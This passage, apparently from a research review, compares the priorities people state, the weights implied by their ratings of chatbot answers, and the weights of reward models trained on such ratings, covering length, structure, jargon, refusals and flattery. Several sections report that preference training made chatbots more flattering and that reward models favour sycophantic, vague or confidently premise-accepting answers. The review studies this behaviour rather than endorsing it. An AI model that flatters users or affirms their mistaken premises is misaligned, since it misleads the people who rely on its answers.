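The first measure was a feature of the text that might indicate the attribute. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The second was a weighted mix of 12 text features, fitted to predict how participants perceived the answers on each attribute. The third was based only on the model's reputation, meaning how other participants had rated its answers on the attribute. The researchers estimated the mixes and reputations from half the participants and tested them on the other half, so nobody's own perceptions affected the measures used for them.

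The table gives the estimates of γ, in rating points, when all three measures are in the same equation.

| Attribute | Text feature | γ for text feature | γ for weighted mix | γ for model's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to the person's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Well written | Few defects, such as cut-off endings | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
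| Factual | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Multiple viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safe | Phrases expressing caution | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Helpful | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

A researcher would conclude that people's priorities were unrelated to their ratings if they had only the text features, but would conclude the opposite if they had only the reputations.

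Only two of the seven text features, those for good writing and multiple viewpoints, were clearly related to the perceptions they were meant to represent. The feature for factuality was based on capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to participants' perceptions of factuality. An answer that names the wrong president of South Africa has as many capitalised words as one that names the right president. The weighted mixes, which should have been better, also predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. After correction for multiple comparisons, the average γ for the mixes can't be distinguished statistically from that for the text features or the reputations, so the only clear difference is between the text features and the reputations.

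Models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the others (average correlation 0.92), so the result might show only that people prefer models that are good overall. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing each model's overall reputation, leaving only its particular strengths. The average γ fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. When they mismatched the attributes, for instance by pairing the priority for safety with the reputation for creativity, it was −0.06. People who put factuality first did seem to favour the models that others found factual.

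These effects are small, however. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart, and an average γ of 0.85 would account for very little of that gap. Each model also has a single reputation score, so its correct answers and its mistakes get the same score. Developers therefore can't learn from this result what people rewarded in an answer.

### Length and requests about length

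Length had the largest weight of the 12 text features, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation received 5.56 more points, if its other features were the same. Similarity to the prompt had the next largest weight, 3.69. The survey also had no questions about lists and headings, which added 1.93 points, or refusal language, which subtracted 2.14. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, although people had rated safety at 80 out of 100.

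Kirk and colleagues had tried to prevent this by instructing the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, but the models didn't always comply, and the remaining variation in length still had an effect. The effect continued later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, though it was only 1.84 points.

Longer answers can contain more information, so these figures don't establish that people reward length itself. Participants perceived the longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but nobody checked the facts or varied length independently of content.

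Someone could honestly say "I chose this answer because it was more informative" without mentioning length. The reasons participants gave for their choices were closely related to how they rated the answer on the same attribute, with a standardised association of 0.55, compared with only about 0.05 for length. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to offer plausible reasons like these. But participants rated answers and gave their reasons at the same time and in similar words, so some of the agreement may come from the questionnaire.

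Participants' open-ended comments were more informative about length. After each conversation, participants described what had been good or bad about it, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. The rules flagged at least one request for a shorter answer from 7 per cent of participants and at least one for a longer answer from 24 per cent. They missed many indirect requests and caught only about a fifth of all requests, based on an independent coder's reading of a sample. About a quarter of the requests they flagged were false alarms.

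Even so, people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The weight changed by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of requests. If this trend continued in a straight line, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero or slightly below. The relationship was almost as strong when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't simply describing ratings they had just given.

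Knowing a person's relative priorities, such as whether they put factuality above creativity, didn't detectably improve predictions of how much they rewarded length. The original importance ratings, which also reflect how important a person thinks everything is, did help a little, mainly because people who wanted answers to reflect their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted that link, and it may not recur in other data.

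A developer can learn more about how people feel about length by asking about it directly than by asking about general qualities. This is consistent with the studies of homes and diamonds, in which people could report how much weight they gave to specific cues that the researchers had named. However, participants wrote their requests after reading several answers, and they might not have known what they thought about length before then.

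### Too few conversations per person

A developer could also try to estimate each person's weights from that person's ratings. The weights seem to differ from person to person. Chen and colleagues estimated that people's weights on length have an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in 11 prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal. People also differed reliably in their weights on four other features, including refusals and lists.

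But those estimates describe how much people vary as a group. To see whether they could estimate an individual's weights, the researchers randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The correlation between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.02 across the 12 features, so a person's weights in one half barely predicted their weights in the other.

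This is unsurprising given how little data there was. The median participant had six conversations, so each half had three conversations and about 11 rated answers. Because the equation compares answers only within a conversation, those 11 answers provide about eight independent comparisons, too few to determine 12 weights. By comparison, the GPs in Plymouth judged 130 patients each, and Dawes recommended 15 or 20 cases per cue.

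The weight each person gave to length also varied from one conversation to another, by about as much as the average weight varied from person to person. Some of the variation between conversations was systematic. For example, length counted for more when the prompt was long or the subject was controversial.

Chen and colleagues confirmed with simulations that such low correlations are compatible with real differences between people. When the simulated people differed as much as the estimates implied, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test needs to be, gives a rough idea of how much more data would help:

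reliability with k times as much data = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the two halves, which was 0.044. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would require a k of about 51, or about 150 conversations per person, since each half had three. The true number may be lower, because regression estimates improve quickly once there are clearly more cases than cues.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, people's past choices conveyed their attitudes to risk to an AI agent better than their own descriptions did, and that a few well-chosen questions provided much of the benefit. A standard economic model of each person's choices, which needs little more than one number for how much the person dislikes risk, did as well as the AI agent. Estimating one number takes far fewer choices than estimating 12 weights.

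### Predicting the next choice

Individual weights might help with prediction even if they are inaccurate. To test this, Chen and colleagues started with a model that used the same weights for everyone. In 65.8 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
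|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, applied to model reputations | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Reasons given in other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| The person's own weights on text features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| The person's taste in models | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
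| Written requests about length and format | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The most useful kind of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike improved accuracy more than eight times as much. Several kinds of personal information made the predictions worse, because the model had to estimate extra weights and fitted some of the noise.

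Accuracy can't reach 100 per cent, because people don't always agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers looked for differences of at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how common such differences are. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time.

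That figure implies a limit on accuracy. If a person prefers one of two responses with probability q each time, two independent choices will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. So even a model that always picked the response each person usually prefers would be right only about 80 per cent of the time. The limit for PRISM could be quite different, because the test was small and used a different kind of answer, but 65.8 per cent is probably closer to the best possible result than it looks.

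### The same people two years later

Predicting old ratings is only an indirect test of personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation directly by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants in 2025. They trained two versions of a small chatbot directly on the 2023 ratings, without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's preferences together, and the other also learned a short numerical code for each person. Each participant then compared these two versions with the original chatbot and with one that had been given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

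| Chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's preferences, with a code for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% |
| Original | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, participants rated the chatbot with individual codes 5.8 points higher than the original on a scale from 0 to 100, and the chatbot without codes 4.3 points higher. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from preferences that people shared. This fits the small gains that Chen and colleagues found, although the individual codes did add a detectable 1.5 points or so. The chatbot without codes may also have been slightly personalised, if people came back with the same kinds of prompts they had written in 2023.

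The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence against stated preferences. Some of the descriptions contained only demographic facts, and the others combined what people had said they wanted with summaries of their past conversations and ratings. The chatbots with descriptions also gave the shortest answers, and in the first round, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant choosing an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, these chatbots no longer did significantly worse than the original in people's choices and rankings.

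When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People may find it easy to agree with their own words, but fewer than half edited them when given the chance, and most of the edits were small. Changed preferences are therefore unlikely to explain a gap between stated priorities and ratings, especially in the original study, where people gave both in a single session.

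Training on preferences also made the chatbots more flattering, as scored by a language model. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with higher flattery scores, even after the researchers controlled for length. OpenAI saw the same tendency with GPT-4o, but in this experiment all participants could compare the flattering answers with others. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they approved of being flattered.

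### Readers of fiction

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, including how important they found qualities such as original style and rich characters. Each reader then compared 100 pairs of passages, mostly from novels, stories and poems, and chose one from each pair. The readers agreed with one another only slightly.

A language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent, while the best methods based on the survey reached 61 to 63 per cent. The first figure is probably too high, so the comparison probably overstates how much more choices reveal than statements do. Chung and colleagues scored the model on its test pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. With only ten test pairs, a model that guessed at random in every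 round would average a best score of about 74 per cent. A real model's predictions change less between rounds, so the inflation must be smaller, but nobody can tell how much smaller from the published figures.

Logistic regression on a reader's own choices, a simpler method that didn't involve picking the best round, predicted about 62 per cent of choices correctly, no better than the survey. The survey's result is also less impressive than it looks, because some of its accuracy must come from tastes that most readers share. A language model with no information about the readers predicted the majority's choices about as well as a model trained on them.

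The study doesn't show clearly whether choices or statements are more informative about a reader. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have used the wrong questions, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how statements relate to choices, or that the statements may contradict the choices. The first explanation is plausible, because knowing that someone reads to relax and likes crime novels doesn't help much in predicting which of two 150-word passages they will prefer.

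### Poor insight, poor measures or changing context

The result for model reputations and the link between requests and the weight on length both count against the view that people have no idea what they value. If that view were right, people's priorities would be unrelated to their ratings however the researchers measured the attributes. A milder lack of self-insight could still explain a gap between priorities and ratings. Testing this would require comparing each person's priorities with accurate estimates of that person's weights, which six conversations can't provide.

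Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the measures didn't match what people meant. Someone who asks for factual answers has in mind a quality they perceive, not capitalised words. This explanation fits the order of the three averages, but so does a difference in reliability. A reputation combines many people's perceptions, so it contains less random error than a feature of one short answer, and random error in a measure pushes γ towards zero. Reputations might therefore show more alignment only because they are more reliable, which the researchers acknowledge. Independent ratings of how factual each answer was would help distinguish the two explanations, because they could be both reliable and specific to the answer.

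Stated priorities differ from what people reward partly because priorities change with context. If length matters more to someone in answers about abortion than in answers about recipes, no single statement of priorities can be right for both, and they can't express the difference on a slider even if they are aware of it.

All of this evidence is observational, and much of it is exploratory. Chen and colleagues had planned to test the text features and, as a secondary check, the reputations. They added the three-way comparison and the analysis of written requests later. The participants were online workers talking to models from 2023, whose answers had a median length of 57 words and stopped mid-sentence about 13 per cent of the time. A reader who wants more than 57 words may well want fewer than the several hundred that a current chatbot often writes, so the weight of 5.56 shouldn't be applied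 to newer models.

The study fitted equations directly to ratings and didn't train a neural reward model. Its results suggest that a reward model trained on these ratings would probably learn to score longer answers higher, but the effect of length might be stronger or weaker than it was for the participants.

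## Whether trained reward models weigh features as people do

A researcher could test whether a reward model weighs features as the people whose judgments trained it do by giving both the same counterfactual pairs. The studies so far each do part of this. Some compare reward models with people who had no role in training them, and others analyse the training labels or compare reward models with one another.

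### Rewriting an answer twice

Comparing a reward model's average scores for long and short answers would mix the effect of length with the effects of correlated features. Asking a language model to lengthen each answer without changing anything else is better, though language models usually change other features too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these unwanted changes as follows:

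1. A language model rewrites the response to add the feature, or to remove it if it was already there.
2. The language model rewrites the result to reverse the change.
3. The researcher ignores the original and compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites.
4. The average difference over many responses is the effect of the feature.

One example tests whether a film review's score depends on starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite, which starts with "It" again but has no typos, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated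 effect of zero. When the researchers put typos into more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, estimates from simpler methods showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

The method works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. Length is a difficult case because a language model may add a fact when it lengthens an answer and drop one when it shortens an answer, and these changes won't cancel.

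When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in the simple averages. They concluded that reward models' reputation for favouring length may come mainly from poor measurement. They did not test whether people respond to length in the same way.

### Five features and a new group of raters

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added human judgments. The researchers used the same method to make counterfactual pairs for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took the questions for length, structure and jargon from a public chatbot site. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing,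 which call for specific answers.

The researchers tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided which answer was better. The researchers rated the pairs for vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. Online workers in the United States and Britain rated the pairs for the other features.

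On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The table shows how often the reward models and the humans chose the version with more of the feature. The last column, derived from the agreement rates Bharadwaj and colleagues report, leaves out pairs where neither answer had a majority.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more | Human majority chose it | Pairs on which all three raters agreed |
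|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | 14 of 89 |
| Structure | 90% | 90% | 40 of 95 |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | 61% | much less often | 56 of 98 |

Structure is a clear exception. People liked lists as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6 per cent of those pairs. Sycophancy is a partial exception. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but often for different questions, so the two disagreed on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Three language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

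The reward models and the raters disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, in over half the pairs. If they had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have disagreed on about 49 per cent of the jargon pairs. The reward models' choices between plain and technical answers were therefore almost unrelated to people's.

The disagreement about length is harder to interpret because the raters disagreed with one another. All three agreed on only 16 per cent of pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree on 25 per cent, although the raters could also call a tie. Even a reward model with people's exact weights would often disagree with such an unstable majority. The overall rates are more informative because random errors on individual pairs tend to cancel. Reward models chose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time and people 34 per cent, a difference that is hard to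 attribute to noise alone.

PRISM's participants, by contrast, favored longer answers. But the answers they rated were very short, while GPT-4o wrote the answers in this study with no word limit and then lengthened them. If people prefer longer answers only up to a point, length has no single weight for a reward model to recover.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated the correlation between how much more of a feature an answer had and whether it was chosen. People's choices leaned slightly towards answers with less of a feature (−0.12, averaged over the five features), while a reward model's leaned more strongly towards answers with more (+0.36).

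### Who labelled the training data

The raters in this study did not label the reward models' training data, so the models could have perfectly learned the weights of the judges who did and still disagreed with the raters. All four models were trained on a collection described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), and few of its labels are human choices between two responses.

| Source | Pairs | What decided which response was better |
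|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | people's ratings of each response's helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | a rule that harmful requests should be refused and harmless ones answered |

The collection's creators list both HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix as labelled by people, which would make 17 per cent of the pairs human. But for WildGuardMix they applied the rule themselves, using labels for whether a request was harmful and whether a response refused it. They also kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model got right. The four reward models were trained on a later version of the collection that omits about 5,000 Magpie pairs, but the proportions are similar.

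Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs, whose labels they describe as human preferences. When only one response in a pair was structured, the label favoured it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. They suggest that reward models learn and exaggerate such slight imbalances. This may be true of structure, which the models chose 90 per cent of the time in the new pairs, but it doesn't fit jargon, which they chose 48 per cent of the time, less often than the training labels did. The comparison is rough, because training responses with more jargon may also have been better in other ways. Still, the models chose jargon at a rate closer to that of their training labels than to that of the new raters.

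The 39.4 per cent figure should therefore worry a developer who wants a chatbot that people like. But it doesn't show that training failed to recover the judges' weights, because another reward model did most of the judging and no one tested which response in each counterfactual pair ArmoRM scores higher.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference. They retrained each model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes adding a few hundred ordinary pairs. Average disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

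Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −17.8 to +11.0. For structure and sycophancy it rose by about four points, also within the margin of error. The method assumes that each feature is always a fault, so it enforces the researchers' criterion rather than the raters' weights, and it taught the models to mark down lists that people liked.

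Retraining reduced how often the models chose the vaguer answer by 30 points but hardly changed their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better response.

### What preference data can reveal

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, so they could not have discovered one that nobody suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract features from the preference data instead. Their method has three steps:

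1. They convert the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its values.
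3. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how it affects the choice, controlling for length:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the amount of the feature in A minus the amount in B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the feature's weight.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They find what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features on which the responses differ enough for a choice to be informative. The third step finds expressed preferences, the features that predict the choices.

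Participants in PRISM and the later Community Alignment dataset received the same instruction to discuss their values with a chatbot. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content because they came from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values. Training a reward model on PRISM alone would provide little evidence about some of the values that Community Alignment was designed to measure.

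Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale of predictive performance where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features averaged 0.672 and a 3-billion-parameter reward model averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance. The remaining third could come from features the method missed, combinations of features, or details that have no short description.

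The features also resembled the reasons people gave. Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. Of these, 60.4 per cent matched at least one of the four or so features active in the pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random. This shows that people mention real differences between the responses. Those differences may not have decided the choice, though, because a feature is active whenever the responses differ on it, and someone who invented a plausible reason after reading both answers would probably also mention a visible difference.

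Judges' choices can also misrepresent what they valued. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The annotators were apparently penalising irrelevance. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability would predict their choices well on these questions but badly where sustainability is relevant, such as on a question about recycling.

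Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. Many developers combine such datasets and therefore pool judges who disagree.

These analyses describe the labels, and a reward model trained on the labels could use different features. Movva and colleagues tested the link between labels and model in one experiment. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refused requests were for toxic material. A reward model trained on these votes answered only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions correctly on a newer version of RewardBench, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained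 the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 per cent, with no clear change in its other scores.

This is good evidence that a reward model learns a strong preference in its labels. The model learned the preference of LMArena's voters, and its low score reflects their disagreement with the people who wrote the benchmark. The experiment supports the revealed-weights view for the direction of one strong preference, but it doesn't show whether the model gave refusals the same weight as the voters did.

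### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

To describe the reward model itself, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI developed ARGO, a method that searches for a rubric that lets a language-model judge reproduce the reward model's preferences. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each to pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's probabilities match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics like the successful ones, and its instructions for the next round include what worked and what didn't.

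ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on judgments from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on judgments from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first ranked relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, with deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and answering confidently. The rubric for the experts' model favoured doing exactly what was asked, getting facts right and keeping refusals short.

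These look like the expected differences between the two groups. But the groups also saw different prompts and responses, so the rubrics can't show how much of the difference comes from the judges. If experts saw more questions on which a chatbot might invent a source, accuracy would matter more in their data even if both groups weighed features the same way.

For the first group, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached an accuracy of about 76 per cent, compared with about 64 per cent for rubrics trained on people's original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out human noise. But a reward model that had dropped half of what people cared about would also be easier to describe, so we can't tell from the gap alone whether the model removed noise or lost some of the judges' criteria.

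A rubric can predict a reward model's choices without describing how the model makes them, as Hoffman warned about equations. Agreement on 76 per cent of pairs leaves room for large differences in weights. The rubrics also became less explicit as they became more accurate. Midway through training, those for the experts' model assigned 30 per cent to fulfilling the task, 20 per cent to accuracy and so on. Later ones mostly dropped the weights and left the weighing to the judge, a second language model, so the final rubric names the criteria but not how much each one counts.

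A better test would use pairs of answers that rival descriptions rank differently. If the first reward model gives concreteness more weight than accuracy, it should score a detailed answer with a small error above a correct but abstract one. Sodhi and colleagues haven't reported such a test. They also say it is unclear whether removing a criterion from a rubric and training on the edited rubric would remove the corresponding behaviour from a chatbot.

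One alternative is to build a reward model whose weights are visible from the start. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) pass a language model's internal activations through a sparse autoencoder and score each response with a weighted sum of the resulting features. The weights therefore describe how the model reaches its score, and changing one affects only the scores of responses in which its feature is active. The feature names are less certain, because GPT-4o supplied them after reading examples. The researchers trained the model on the Skywork collection, so its weights mostly reflect ArmoRM's judgments.

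### The same labels with different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's preferences depend partly on the language model it was built on. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

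The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The language models they were built from already differed in the same way.

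Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models narrowed only during the first third of training. On a different collection, the gap shrank as they added data, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences to remove most of it. Even with that much data, a gap remained between each of these models and one built on a third base model, Qwen.

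The study involved no human judgments, but it is still relevant to whether reward models recover their judges' weights. If two reward models trained on the same labels weigh features differently, at most one of them can match the judges.

The result may be limited to unusual questions. Few people who compare chatbot answers are asked to choose between "love" and "freedom" as one-word replies, so the labels provide little information about which should score higher, and the base model apparently determines the scores instead. The labels should have more influence on features that vary in nearly every pair, such as length. But training a chatbot can also produce responses unlike any that people compared, and the base model could again influence how those are scored.

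### Memorised writers and recruitment waves

The people whose choices form the test are closest to the people who supplied the labels in a study of memorisation by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. The measure of memorisation is

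memorisation = average P(recorded choice) when the pair is in training − average P(recorded choice) when it is not

If the model gives a person's actual choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on that choice and 0.3 when trained without it, the memorisation score is 0.6. The model could reproduce that choice but couldn't have predicted it from other people's choices. The researchers left out all of a person's choices together, so the model couldn't learn that person's tastes from the rest of their data.

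They then related these scores to 84 features of each response and to information about the participants. In PRISM, the most important factor was which chatbot wrote the response. The reward model's input did not identify the chatbots, but the model evidently recognised their styles. It favoured some chatbots' responses and had to memorise the cases where a person chose a response from a less favoured one. Its predictions were also worse when the same chatbot had written both responses.

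Recognising which chatbot wrote a response is a reasonable way to predict PRISM's ratings, because people liked some chatbots more than others. But it is a poor substitute for weighing the response's qualities, and it wouldn't help with a new chatbot, which has no past ratings.

In Community Alignment, where one model wrote every response, the reward model's predictions were much worse for participants with no more than a secondary education. These participants did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all came from a second wave of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward model memorised something about this group's prompts and choices. It is unclear whether that was an effect of the recruitment or a real difference in what these people valued. A reward model with one set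 of weights would have trouble fitting either.

The reward model also predicted that longer responses would win, and it had to memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. The finding shows that the reward model uses length, but not that it gives length more weight than the judges did. If people usually choose the longer response, a model that gave length exactly their average weight would also get many of the exceptions wrong until it had seen them.

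In PRISM, the gap between two ratings indicates the strength of the preference. A model that weighs features as the judges do should predict preferences more easily when the gap is wide. The reward model did so on pairs it was trained on, but on new pairs the size of the gap made little difference unless it was extreme. The model had learned which responses people tend to prefer, but apparently not much about what makes one response far better than another.

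All of these results are associations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair was left out only five times. The reward model had only 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on chatbots and groups of people absent from the training data, where recognising a familiar style would no longer help.

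## An experiment that could tell the three answers apart

No published study appears to have compared the weights judges state, the weights implied by their judgments, and the weights of a reward model trained on those same judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* comes closest because it has priorities and ratings from the same people, but it fits equations to the ratings and doesn't train a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did test reward models, but against people who hadn't labelled the training data.

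Researchers could recruit pharmacists to judge chatbot answers to patients' questions about medicines. The answers could vary in six cues: factual errors, a warning about when to see a doctor, plain wording, length, numbered lists, and agreement with a patient's mistaken belief. Pharmacists are taught that the first three matter, but few would list the others as reasons for preferring an answer. The study could therefore also test whether experts leave out influences they would rather not admit to, which the GP studies could not test.

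### Simulated judges with known weights

A reward model might fail to match the pharmacists' weights because of the training method, too few labels, or a poor measurement of the model's weights. Researchers could check for these problems first by replacing the pharmacists with formulas whose weights they set themselves. They would use the formulas to generate choices, train a reward model on those choices, and measure its weights the same way they plan to in the main experiment. Any gap between the weights they set and the weights they measured would be an error in the procedure.

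Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) ran a small test of this kind in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their method recovers written principles from preference data. A language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, and the method keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the choices. The researchers made three sets of 30 pairs, and the choices in each set followed three known rules. One set used arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the last reversed those choices. The table shows how many of the choices GPT-3.5 Turbo and a fine-tuned reward model reproduced.

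| Rules behind the choices | GPT-3.5 Turbo without principles | GPT-3.5 Turbo with recovered principles | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% | 100% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| The reverse | 0% | 84% | 100% |

The recovered principles worked even when they went against the language model's own preferences. The reward model's perfect scores mean little, because the researchers tested it on its training pairs. They also tested the principles on the same pairs used to recover them. Each pair illustrated a single rule, so the test couldn't show how much one rule counts when it conflicts with another. The researchers would need to have the simulated pharmacists judge pairs in which the cues conflict, and test the reward model on new pairs.

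In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) used a task with such conflicts. They trained a small language model directly on choices between two hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and a random amount. Seven other details, such as the building's age, didn't affect the value but were correlated with it in the training data. To make the model rely less on these details, the researchers added training pairs that differed only in them, with the winner picked at random. They then tested the model with those correlations reversed. It chose the better hotel 74.6 per cent of the time when trained with 500 such pairs drawn at random, and 92.1 per cent of the time when trained with 500 pairs on which an earlier version of the model had most strongly favoured one side.

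According to Moya and colleagues, a reward model can keep relying on irrelevant cues however much data of the same kind developers collect. One possible cause is that the model measures a relevant cue poorly. For example, it may rely on length because it measures accuracy poorly. The simulation should therefore include cues that are hard to measure.

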